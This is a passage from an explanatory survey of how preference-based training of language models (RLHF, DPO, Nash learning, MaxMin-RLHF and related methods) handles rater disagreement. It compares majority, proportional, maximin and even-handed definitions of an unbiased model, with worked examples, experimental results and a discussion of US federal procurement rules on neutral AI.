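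subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every answer, or moving a little probability from one answer to another would help. Preference matching requires $r_i=\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this in, the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ must be $-\log\pi$ plus a constant, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

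The two constants don't affect which policy is best, so the only useful bonus is $-\log\pi$. Its average is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its answers. The bonus must have a weight of exactly one, and the reference model drops out.

Without a reference model, however, training produced gibberish. After preference matching, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so low values usually indicate natural text. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B (7.2 against 5.5). The gibberish probably appears because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless. The reward model never learned to score them, and the entropy bonus gives each one some probability.

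Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to texts that the reference model finds reasonably probable, and keep the usual penalty for the rest. With this change, the gap between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). More than half of the gap remained in both models.

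Slocum and colleagues take a less drastic route. The usual penalty does two jobs at once, keeping the model near the reference model and keeping its answers varied. They give each job its own weight, $\beta$ for the first and (in the notation used here) $\lambda$ for the second. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/\lambda}\;p^{1/\lambda}$$

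Standard training is the case where $\lambda=\beta$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two lopsided reference models above give 65% and 55% instead of 93% and 14%, much closer to the raters' 60%. In experiments with Mistral-7B, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with settings between standard training and full proportion, because quality declined as $\lambda$ grew.

Later theory has mostly narrowed the options. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* cites a 2025 proof by Shi and colleagues that Nash learning cannot match preferences exactly in general. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, also from 2025, proposes that a model should reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size, but offers no algorithm.

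Preference matching also has a weakness that better training would not fix, because it matches the reward model, whose scores often can't reproduce the raters' percentages for three or more answers. In the example, a model trained by preference matching on the fitted scores would give A 37% of the time, B 21% and C 42%, although only 20 of the hundred raters put C first.

Near-copies of an answer also distort the proportions. Suppose raters split evenly between views A and B, and the answers include three interchangeable wordings of A and one of B. All four get the same score, so preference matching gives each of them 25%, and view A appears 75% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe this general sensitivity to clones in their survey of social choice and alignment. The number of wordings depends on how the reference model writes and how the developer samples its output, so it is a poor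 guide to how many people hold a view.

### What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal

Random dictatorship avoids both problems. This rule picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so an answer's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. In the example, it gives A 55%, B 25% and C 20%. Adding extra wordings of A doesn't change A's total probability, because the same 55% of people will still choose some wording of A. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite.

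In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues use random dictatorship as the ideal and define a weaker requirement, population-proportional alignment. Write $w_k$ for the share of people who rank answer $k$ first and $\pi_k$ for the probability that the model gives it. The requirement is

$$\pi_k\ge\alpha\,w_k\quad\text{for every answer }k$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction above zero that may depend on the population. At $\alpha=0.5$, every group gets at least half its share. At $\alpha=1$, only random dictatorship qualifies, since no answer can exceed its share unless another falls short. The Borda rule and Nash learning, without their penalties, fail for every $\alpha$ because they can give a popular answer a probability of zero. No Condorcet-consistent rule can meet the requirement either.

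Developers cannot run random dictatorship on ordinary preference data, because pairwise percentages do not determine how many people rank each answer first. Kim and colleagues prove this by constructing two populations with the same pairwise percentages but different favourites. The columns below do the same for the running example, each describing a hundred people.

| Ranking | The hundred raters | Second population | Third population |
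|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 55 | 30 | 30 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 25 |

In all three populations, 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer C to B, but their favourites differ. B is the favourite of 25 people in the first population and of nobody in the second. A is the most common favourite in both of those, while in the third C is, by 45 to A's 30. A developer with unlimited pairwise data could not tell which population it came from.

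### A policy built from upper limits

The percentages do impose limits. Everyone who ranks C first also prefers C to A, and only 45% of raters prefer C to A, so at most 45% can rank C first. In general, the share of people who rank an answer first can't exceed the answer's worst result against any rival:

$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}P(y_i\succ y_j)$$

Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to its upper limit $u_i$. In the example:

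| Answer | Worst result against a rival ($u$) | Probability | Share who rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The limits add up to 1.25, so each is divided by 1.25. Because no group can be larger than its limit, every group gets at least $1/1.25$, or 80%, of its share. This holds for all three populations in the earlier table, and a developer can calculate the guarantee from the comparisons without knowing which population is real. C gets more than its share of first choices because the comparisons are consistent with 45% of people preferring it to everything else.

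With only two answers, the limits add up to one and the policy is exactly proportional. With $M$ answers, Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can always guarantee an answer more than $2/M$ of its proportional share. If every comparison is a 50–50 split, there is no reason in the data to favour any answer, so the safest policy gives each one a probability of $1/M$. But the same splits might arise because half of the people rank one answer first and the other half rank it last. That answer's share is then a half, but it gets only $1/M$. The near-copies described above produce this result. With three wordings of A and one of B, B's supporters get 25% of the answers, half of their share.

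The policy also limits what a group can gain by lying. Suppose the 25 people who rank B first falsely claim to prefer A to C. C's upper limit drops to 0.20 and the limits now add up to one, so B's probability rises from 20% to 25%, which is the group's share of the population and the most it can obtain. The lie may not benefit them, because it also raises the probability of A, which they like least, from 44% to 55%.

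To test the method, Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public data set, and drew 100,000 comparisons at a time. They measured the win rate, which is how often a random person prefers the policy's film to one picked blindly, and the proportionality level, which is the smallest ratio, over all the films, between a film's probability and the share of people who rank it first. Standard training had a win rate of 0.78 and Nash learning 0.77, but both had a proportionality level of zero. Their policy had a win rate of 0.60 and a proportionality level of 0.49, which was above the guaranteed level of 0.26. That guarantee was calculated from the upper limits, which averaged 0.189 and so summed to 3.8 over the 20 films.

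A setting that concentrates the policy on the answers with the highest limits can raise the win rate while lowering the proportionality level. At its extreme, the win rate rose to 0.78 and the proportionality level dropped to zero. A proportional policy's lower win rate is not by itself evidence against proportion, since the win rate is higher for a policy that chooses widely preferred films every time.

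Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three tasks. The first had ten questions about people's favourite colour, with ten possible colours and 1,000 simulated people. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. In one task, the groups differed on whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, and in the other, on whether the style should be friendly or unfriendly. Here they measured the win rate against the model before training.

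| Task | Proportional policy: win rate | Proportional policy: level | DPO: win rate | DPO: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Style | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

These results fall well short of what the theory predicts. In the colour task, at least one group got less than a tenth of its share. With two groups that each favour their own answer, the policy should be exactly proportional, but the levels were 0.14 and 0.50. Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall, because GPT-4.1 judged which group each answer suited. The table shows that the method can run on a language model and moves it towards proportion, though it barely beat DPO on the expertise task.

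### A set of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, the reward models that score it higher should have 60% of the weight. The developer then trains one policy for each reward model. To answer in proportion, the system picks a policy at random according to the weights.

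Three reward models together can reproduce the percentages in the example, which no single reward model could. The first ranks the answers A, C, B and has a weight of 0.55, the second ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.25, and the third ranks them C, B, A with a weight of 0.20. Developers don't need to know who the raters are or sort them into demographic groups, which matters because people in the same group often disagree.

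However, a set based on the second population in the earlier table would be just as well calibrated, and its policies would never give B. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot determine which set is right, and aim only to find one that fits the data. Pairwise calibration is therefore weaker than proportion across answers. It preserves the disagreement in the comparisons but may misjudge how many people like each answer best.

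They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), but that an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward models. Another theorem shows that members with extreme views can be removed while keeping the set fairly well calibrated. It excludes few views on contested questions, because it counts a member as extreme only if it disagrees with a random rater at least twice as often as the best single ranking does. In the example, the best single ranking already disagrees on 38% of comparisons, so a member would have to disagree on at least 76% to count as extreme. The ranking B, C, A disagrees on 62%, so it would stay. Supporters of proportion may welcome this, but a developer who hoped to filter out objectionable views would need another method.

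Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the raters' percentages and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting the weights after every addition. They tried this on four data sets in which several judges assessed each pair. With just two to four reward models, the set matched the percentages on new prompts better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice could. Such a model is easy to beat because it in effect predicts 0% or 100% for every pair, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%. The method also needs several judgments per pair, which many developers don't pay for.

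### Asking for first choices instead

If pairwise comparisons are the obstacle, developers could instead collect rankings or ask people to pick the best of several answers, as Halpern and colleagues suggest. The rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT did include people's top choices, but usually only one person ranked the answers to each prompt.

Other researchers start from surveys, which record people's choices directly. Few have tried to make a model's output match the distribution of survey answers, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One method that tries to do this, Modular Pluralism (2024), uses separate language models to stand in for communities such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights them by population. It relies on each model representing its community accurately, which is hard to check. *Demographic Pluralism*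 (2026) generates personas and their perspectives instead, and came 8.4% to 26.4% closer to real survey answers than Modular Pluralism did. Its score is based on the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options, so it's unclear whether longer answers would follow the same proportions.

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that models match human distributions better before they are trained to follow instructions than afterwards, though they are also less usable before that training. Sorensen's remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on more than 40 data sets in which it must infer from examples what spread of answers to produce. This improved both instruction-following and several measures of pluralism, so some of the loss seems to come from how developers train models to follow instructions rather than from the ability to follow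 them.

### Each user sees one draw

A person who asks a question once and gets answer A learns nothing about B, even if other users are reading B. Giving answers in proportion to the population may therefore be fair to the public while leaving each reader with a one-sided view.

A supporter can reply that majority rule gives everyone A, while answering in proportion lets some people see B. This reply works if the concern is public opinion as a whole. It doesn't help a person who wants to understand a dispute, who would be better served by a single answer covering several views. Random variation can also be a fault in itself. Sorensen and colleagues say that distributional pluralism may be unsuitable for customer support, where a company needs predictable answers.

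Matching first choices in proportion also ignores how well an answer serves as a compromise. With the satisfaction values assumed for the example, average satisfaction is 0.53 under random dictatorship, 0.55 if the model always gives A, and 0.68 if it always gives C. Kim's policy averages 0.56, slightly more than random dictatorship, but only because uncertainty about first choices happens to help C. Kim and colleagues say that their requirement considers only first choices, and they leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

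Halpern and colleagues, who develop these methods, write that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population. They recommend random sampling mainly for creative work such as stories. This weakens the original case considerably, because the income-inequality question is highly contested.

### Errors would earn a share

If 10% of people hold a false or harmful view, a strictly proportional model would repeat it in 10% of its answers on the subject. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem for false views by requiring preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest filtering out unreasonable answers before calculating the shares. If three views have 70%, 20% and 10% support and the filter removes the last, the other two get about 78% and 22%.

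This is a sensible repair, but much of the decision now depends on the filter. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A developer must still decide how much evidence and how many people are enough. Two developers who both favour proportion could set different thresholds for answers about, say, the safety of nuclear power, and the choice of threshold could affect the output more than the proportions do.

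A proportional model would also reproduce rating mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer, but one rater in ten clicks the wrong button. A proportional model would give the worse answer 10% of the time, while majority rule would remove the error. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the data that Slocum and colleagues used, and they note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. They suggest this noise as a reason full proportionality lowered quality in their tests. A developer could ask the same raters twice and treat only stable disagreements as differences in values, but this would cost more.

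### Which population?

A model can be proportional only to a particular group, such as its raters, its users, the citizens of one country or everyone alive. Sorensen and colleagues see no obvious choice of group for a model with users in many countries. Majority rule also requires choosing a population, so this difficulty doesn't favour either definition. It is more visible with proportionality because the developer has to name a target before measuring how closely the model matches it.

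The choice of population may also matter less than it seems. Sorensen and colleagues compared how countries and language models answered international surveys, using a distance that is zero when two sets of answers are identical. The United States and Japan were 0.26 apart, while every language model tested was at least 0.33 from each country. Matching either country exactly would have brought any of those models closer to both.

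For most open-ended prompts, nobody has surveyed any population, so the developer can estimate its views only from the raters. With about 40 raters, as for InstructGPT, the standard error on a 55% share would be about eight percentage points even if they were a random sample. An error of that size would make a proportional model give the answer eight percentage points too often or too rarely, but under majority rule it could change which answer wins.

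## Unbiased as protecting minorities from being overridden

Majority rule and proportional answers both give larger groups more influence. A third view holds that a group's size shouldn't determine how well a model serves it. On this view, a model is unbiased if it doesn't sacrifice any group for the convenience of the others, and the main measure is how well the worst-off group does.

### The arguments of Mill and Rawls

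The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), objected to the phrase "self-government" because the people who hold power are not always the people subject to it. He wrote that a majority "may desire to oppress a part of their number", and he thought a society needs precautions against this as much as against any other abuse of power. *John Stuart Mill*, a study guide to the book, explains that he feared the pressure of collective opinion as well as oppressive laws. A language model can't pass laws, but one that gives millions of people the majority's view could add to that pressure.

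Equal votes don't remove the problem. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that majority rule can meet every formal condition of equality and still leave persistent minorities unequal, because being numerous is a form of power. In the earlier case, 45 people lost every vote to the same 55, so if everyone pays the same subscription, the 45 pay as much as the majority for a worse product.

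John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argued that, once everyone had the same basic liberties, they would want the worst-off to be as well off as possible. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models of people's preferences. The corresponding rule for a language model is maximin, which is to choose the policy under which the worst-off group is as well off as possible.

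A common objection is that someone who knew the size of each group, but not which one they belonged to, would choose whatever gives the highest average satisfaction. Rawls thought extra caution was reasonable when people can't estimate their chances, have little to gain above a guaranteed minimum, and might face an outcome they could hardly accept. Those conditions may hold for prompts about medical care or welfare benefits, but hardly for a dispute about whether answers should be chatty.

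Mill's argument supports limiting what a majority may do to other people. Rawls's goes further and supports improving the position of the worst-off even when nobody is oppressing them.

### Why one reward model fits small groups badly

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) brought maximin into preference training. It starts from a proof that one reward model cannot fit groups that disagree. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group in which 90% prefer a short answer to a long one, and the other 20% belong to a group in which only 10% do. Across all raters, 74% prefer the short answer. That is 16 percentage points from the larger group's rate and 64 from the smaller group's. With two groups, the error for each is the difference between their rates multiplied by the other group's share of raters.

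The general result concerns the parameters of the reward model:

$$\lVert \phi^{*}-\phi_u^{*}\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}$$

Here $\phi^{*}$ are the parameters that fit the pooled data, $\phi_u^{*}$ are those that fit group $u$ alone, and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the raters. The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and $D$ is an upper bound on the size of the model's features. A further theorem shows that the mismatch extends to the policy, which scores worse with the group than a policy trained for that group alone.

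Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that maximin would avoid the problem. If groups want different answers, any single policy will fall short for someone. The bound applies to the majority too, although it is lower for them. The proof does show that under standard training, small, distinctive groups bear most of the shortfall caused by disagreement. Whether that is unfair depends on arguments like Mill's and Rawls's.

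### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method first sorts raters into groups by their choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each rater to the group whose model makes that rater's past choices most probable, refits each model to its members' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This requires a record of which rater made which comparison.

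The policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score under the current policy and takes an ordinary training step towards that group's reward. A different group may be lowest in the next round.

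In the example of the hundred raters, maximin without the penalty always gives C. The 55 who favour A and the 25 who favour B then each have a satisfaction of 0.6, and the 20 who favour C have 1. Always giving A would leave the worst-off at 0, and random dictatorship would leave them at 0.35. No mixture of answers is better for the worst-off than always giving C. If the model gives C with probability $c$, the satisfaction of an A supporter and a B supporter adds up to $1+0.2c$, which is at most 1.2, so they can't both be above 0.6.

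This assumes that a second choice is worth 0.6. If it were worth less than 0.5, maximin would mix the answers. At 0.1, it would give each answer a third of the time, and every group's satisfaction would be about 0.37.

### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and one fifth wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while maximin training produced short, positive ones.

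They then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on three pairs of groups with opposed tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When the first group had ten raters for every one in the second, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, and the minority figure is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell gives the first group's figure, then the second's.

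| Pair of groups | Maximin | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the raters behind the maximin model as evenly split, so the middle column is a fairer comparison than the ten-to-one column, against which maximin looks best. Compared with the middle column, the second group gains between two and eight points under maximin. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of roughly seven points.

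The method also has a weakness that doesn't show when raters are evenly split between groups. Each reward model learns only from its own group's data, so a small group gets a poor one. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this by varying the minority's share. Its alternative learns a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's own data only to weight those traits. Both methods then apply maximin.

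In their film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser degree, short. In a mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanation. These are the minority's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
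|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Maximin training with the groups' true scores, which no developer would have, reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on maths. Sharing data between the groups helped most when the minority was tiny. On the maths task, separate reward models did better at minority shares of 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the traits shared by both groups didn't fit it perfectly. Mukherjee and colleagues built both tasks so that the groups had something in common, and a minority that shared nothing with the majority would benefit less from sharing data.

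Other successors change different parts of the method. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to DPO, with no reward model, and lets the developer set how much the worst-off group counts:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_{g}\mu_g L_g+\chi\,\max_{g}L_g$$

$L_g$ is the training loss for group $g$ and $\mu_g$ is its weight in the average. At $\chi=0$ only the average matters, and at $\chi=1$ only the worst-off group does. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives majority and minority users separate reference models, because an ordinary reference model may already favor the majority, and the penalty would then push the policy in the same direction. *APPA* (2026) reports the lowest group score alongside the average, so that readers can see when a group does badly despite a good average.

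Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 56% of one group's choices and about 41% of each of the other two's. Separate reward models raised the figures to 64%, 69% and 73%. Gopinadh and colleagues describe this as a majority dominating minorities, but the groups were the same size, so group size can't explain the gap. The single model was right only 47% of the time overall, which is worse than chance. The experiment shows that a single reward model can predict one group's choices better than another's even when the groups are the same size. It doesn't test maximin, because they trained no policy.

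### Floors and vetoes

A developer who accepts Mill's argument but not Rawls's could guarantee each group a minimum level of satisfaction and otherwise follow the majority. Suppose the developer in the example wants the model to give A as often as possible while keeping every group's satisfaction at 0.2 or higher. The model then gives A 75% of the time and B and C 12.5% of the time each. A's supporters have a satisfaction of about 0.83, compared with 0.6 under maximin.

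The limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues study are floors of this kind. They prove that the best policy under such floors maximises a weighted total, with extra weight for exactly the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Maximin is the special case in which the developer raises a common floor until no policy could meet a higher one, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

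They tried several floors on the preferences of 2,387 real people who had compared language models' answers. Without a floor, both standard training and the policy with the highest total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. The loss came from a small number of people. These results rely on summarizing each person's preferences in 15 features.

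A floor on average satisfaction still lets a model give a very harmful answer some of the time. A veto rules out particular answers. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving groups vetoes in proportion to their size. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) states the formula. If there are $m$ answers, a group with a share $s$ of the people can veto

$$\lceil m s\rceil-1$$

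of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, the 45 people who rank A last can veto one answer, since $3\times0.45$ rounds up to 2. They remove A. The 55 who rank B last can also veto one answer and remove B, which leaves C. As *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains, Moulin proved that at least one answer always survives.

Near-copies are a problem here too, because they can protect an answer from a veto. If the list contained three wordings of A, there would be five answers and the 45 would have two vetoes, one too few to remove all three. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts the veto to AI systems by measuring shares of the space of possible policies instead of counting answers, but extra wordings would enlarge that space as well.

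A proportional veto depends on a group's size, not on how badly an answer would hurt its members. With three answers, it takes more than a third of the people to veto one, so neither the 25 nor the 20 could do so alone, while a large enough group could veto an answer it merely dislikes. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) instead proposes a floor based on external standards, and accepts that this floor would overrule many of people's actual preferences. Such a floor could protect a group of any size, but someone would have to choose the standards, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set theirs.

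### A tiny group can steer the model

Maximin ignores how many people are in the worst-off group. Suppose the hundred raters are joined by one more who values only a fourth answer, D, which is worth nothing to anyone else. Maximin now gives D 37.5% of the time and C the rest. Adding this one person lowers average satisfaction among the original hundred from 0.68 to 0.43. A proportional model would give D about 1% of the time.

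A supporter can reply that numbers shouldn't matter when the stakes are high enough, and that one person's safety can outweigh mild inconvenience to a hundred. But maximin would treat this rater the same way whether D prevented an injury or satisfied an unusual taste. A better reply is that Rawls had broad social positions in mind, not single individuals. Developers could set a minimum group size or use the blended objective with $\chi$ below 1.

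The experiments make the objection more serious, because a small group may pull the model towards a poor estimate of what the group wants. When the minority made up 5% of the raters in Mukherjee and colleagues' maths task, the maximin model's answers beat those of a model trained on the true scores only 5% of the time, as measured by the minority's true scores. In such a case, the majority could make concessions without the minority gaining much. This is a strong reason to prefer a floor, which constrains the policy only when somebody would fall below it.

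### Comparing satisfaction between groups

To find the worst-off group, a developer has to compare satisfaction across groups. Pairwise comparisons don't allow this, because they fix only the differences between scores within each group. In the example, adding ten points to every score for B's and C's supporters would leave the comparisons unchanged, but A's supporters would then always have the lowest score, and maximin would give A every time.

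Alamdari and colleagues raise a similar problem for rewards inferred from people's behaviour, where even the scale is arbitrary. Halving the scores that A's supporters give would not change what they want, but maximin would then choose A 37.5% of the time and C 62.5%. Majority rule and random dictatorship avoid this problem because they use only the order of people's preferences.

Developers could rescale the scores so that each group's favourite answer is worth 1 and its least favourite 0, as in the example. This makes the calculation possible but assumes that every group has equally much at stake. A group slightly irritated by its least favourite answer would count the same as a group endangered by its least favourite.

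Gowaikar and colleagues compare errors instead of satisfaction, judging a preference model by its highest error for any one person. This is easier to defend than comparing satisfaction because errors have the same meaning for everyone, but it only measures how well the model predicts what people want. Someone who chose answers at random would also look badly served by any model.

Rough comparisons are often enough to identify serious harm. In the earlier case of the college assistant, we don't need an exact scale to see that a poor student who never hears about a grant loses more than a rich student who has to read about one. This supports a floor, whereas maximin needs finer comparisons because it still ranks the groups when all of them are doing reasonably well.

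### Who draws the groups

The choice of groups can change the policy completely, even if nobody's preferences change. The following table applies maximin to the hundred raters, with a second choice worth 0.1 and each group's satisfaction equal to the average satisfaction of its members.

| How the developer groups the raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By first choice, in three groups | 33% | 33% | 33% |
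| A's supporters and everyone else | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Two regions with the same mix of views | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the risk of grouping people by demographics. If opinion splits the same way in every region, the regional averages are identical, so maximin only raises the overall average, and the 45 people who rank A last get nothing. Grouping people by preference would identify them, but they may have nothing else in common, and a shared liking for short answers is a weak reason for special protection. Demographic groups often have a stronger one, because of past discrimination or because an error would hurt them more. Chakraborty and colleagues cite differences of race, age and gender as a reason for their method, but it groups people only by their choices.

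Preference-based groups can also be hard to recover. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm placed every simulated rater in the correct group, but Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters scored only 0.44 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Developers may not have to choose a single way of dividing people into groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let a person belong to many groups at once, such as an age group, a region and a profession. Their method guarantees that each group's average satisfaction is within a fixed factor of what it would be under the best single policy for that group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group under their method could have done 8% better with its own best policy, compared with 28% for the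 worst-served group under Nash learning. Adding groups requires little extra data, but halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed. The developer still has to name the groups in advance, and people in different groups get different answers, so this is partly personalised training.

A theorem about electoral districts shows how general the problem is. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, studies rules that combine preferences within each district, then treat everyone in a district as holding its combined preference and combine again across districts. Such a rule is gerrymander-proof if the result never depends on where the boundaries are. Mori proves that no gerrymander-proof rule can also respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike and treat options alike. The proof needs at least four options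 and an unlimited pool of possible voters, or three options if people also have preferences over lotteries. Adding up each person's satisfaction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is not gerrymander-proof either.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to maximin, because Mori assumes that satisfaction is not comparable between people. If it is comparable, at least two rules are gerrymander-proof. One takes the average within each district and then the average over all the people, which gives the same result whatever the boundaries. The other takes the worst-off person in each district and then the worst-off of those, who is the same person however the districts are drawn. MaxMin-RLHF depends on the grouping because it mixes the two rules, fitting one reward model to everyone in a group and then taking the minimum across groups. A developer could avoid this by using averages throughout, which gives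 the worst-off no special protection, or by applying maximin to individuals, which would let a single rater like the one who wanted D steer the model.

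## Unbiased as treating opposing sides evenly

The results of maximin depend on who draws the groups. On a contested political question, a developer can group people by the side they take. Under this definition, a model is unbiased if it treats the opposing sides equally well, whatever their size. It gives people the same quality of help with a view that has 20% support as with a rival view that has 80%. AI companies and governments mostly mean something like this when they call a model neutral.

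The usual argument for treating opposing sides evenly is that it preserves trust. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) borrow from research on mediation the idea that neutrality exists so that both sides of a conflict keep trusting the same intermediary. A mediator who gave the larger party more time would soon lose the smaller one's trust. Stray, Yang and colleagues would rather have one source that everybody trusts than several that rival camps trust separately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adds that a model is bad at helping people form their own judgments if it argues more persuasively for one side or won't engage with the other side's arguments. Neither reason depends on how many people hold each view.

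### The US order on neutral models

The United States has written a version of this definition into its purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order's one example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out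 about them.

The order doesn't define "neutral" or provide a way to measure it. The word "intentionally" matters because a model can acquire a lean that nobody intended, from the choice of raters or from the way training combines their judgments. And since the rule exempts judgments that users can readily find out about, a vendor could apparently sell a model with a point of view as long as it disclosed that point of view.

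The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) in December. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the reference to DEI. New contracts for language models must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use prompt pairs on political topics. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

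In the online magazine Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. In practice, the vendors' own tests supply much of the definition that the order leaves out.

### Equal help for mirror-image requests

Even-handedness means giving mirror-image requests from opposing sides help of the same quality. If $x$ and $x'$ are two such requests and $q$ is the quality of the help, the requirement is

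$$q(x)\approx q(x')$$

Two equally useless answers would satisfy this formula, so a test also has to check that both answers are helpful.

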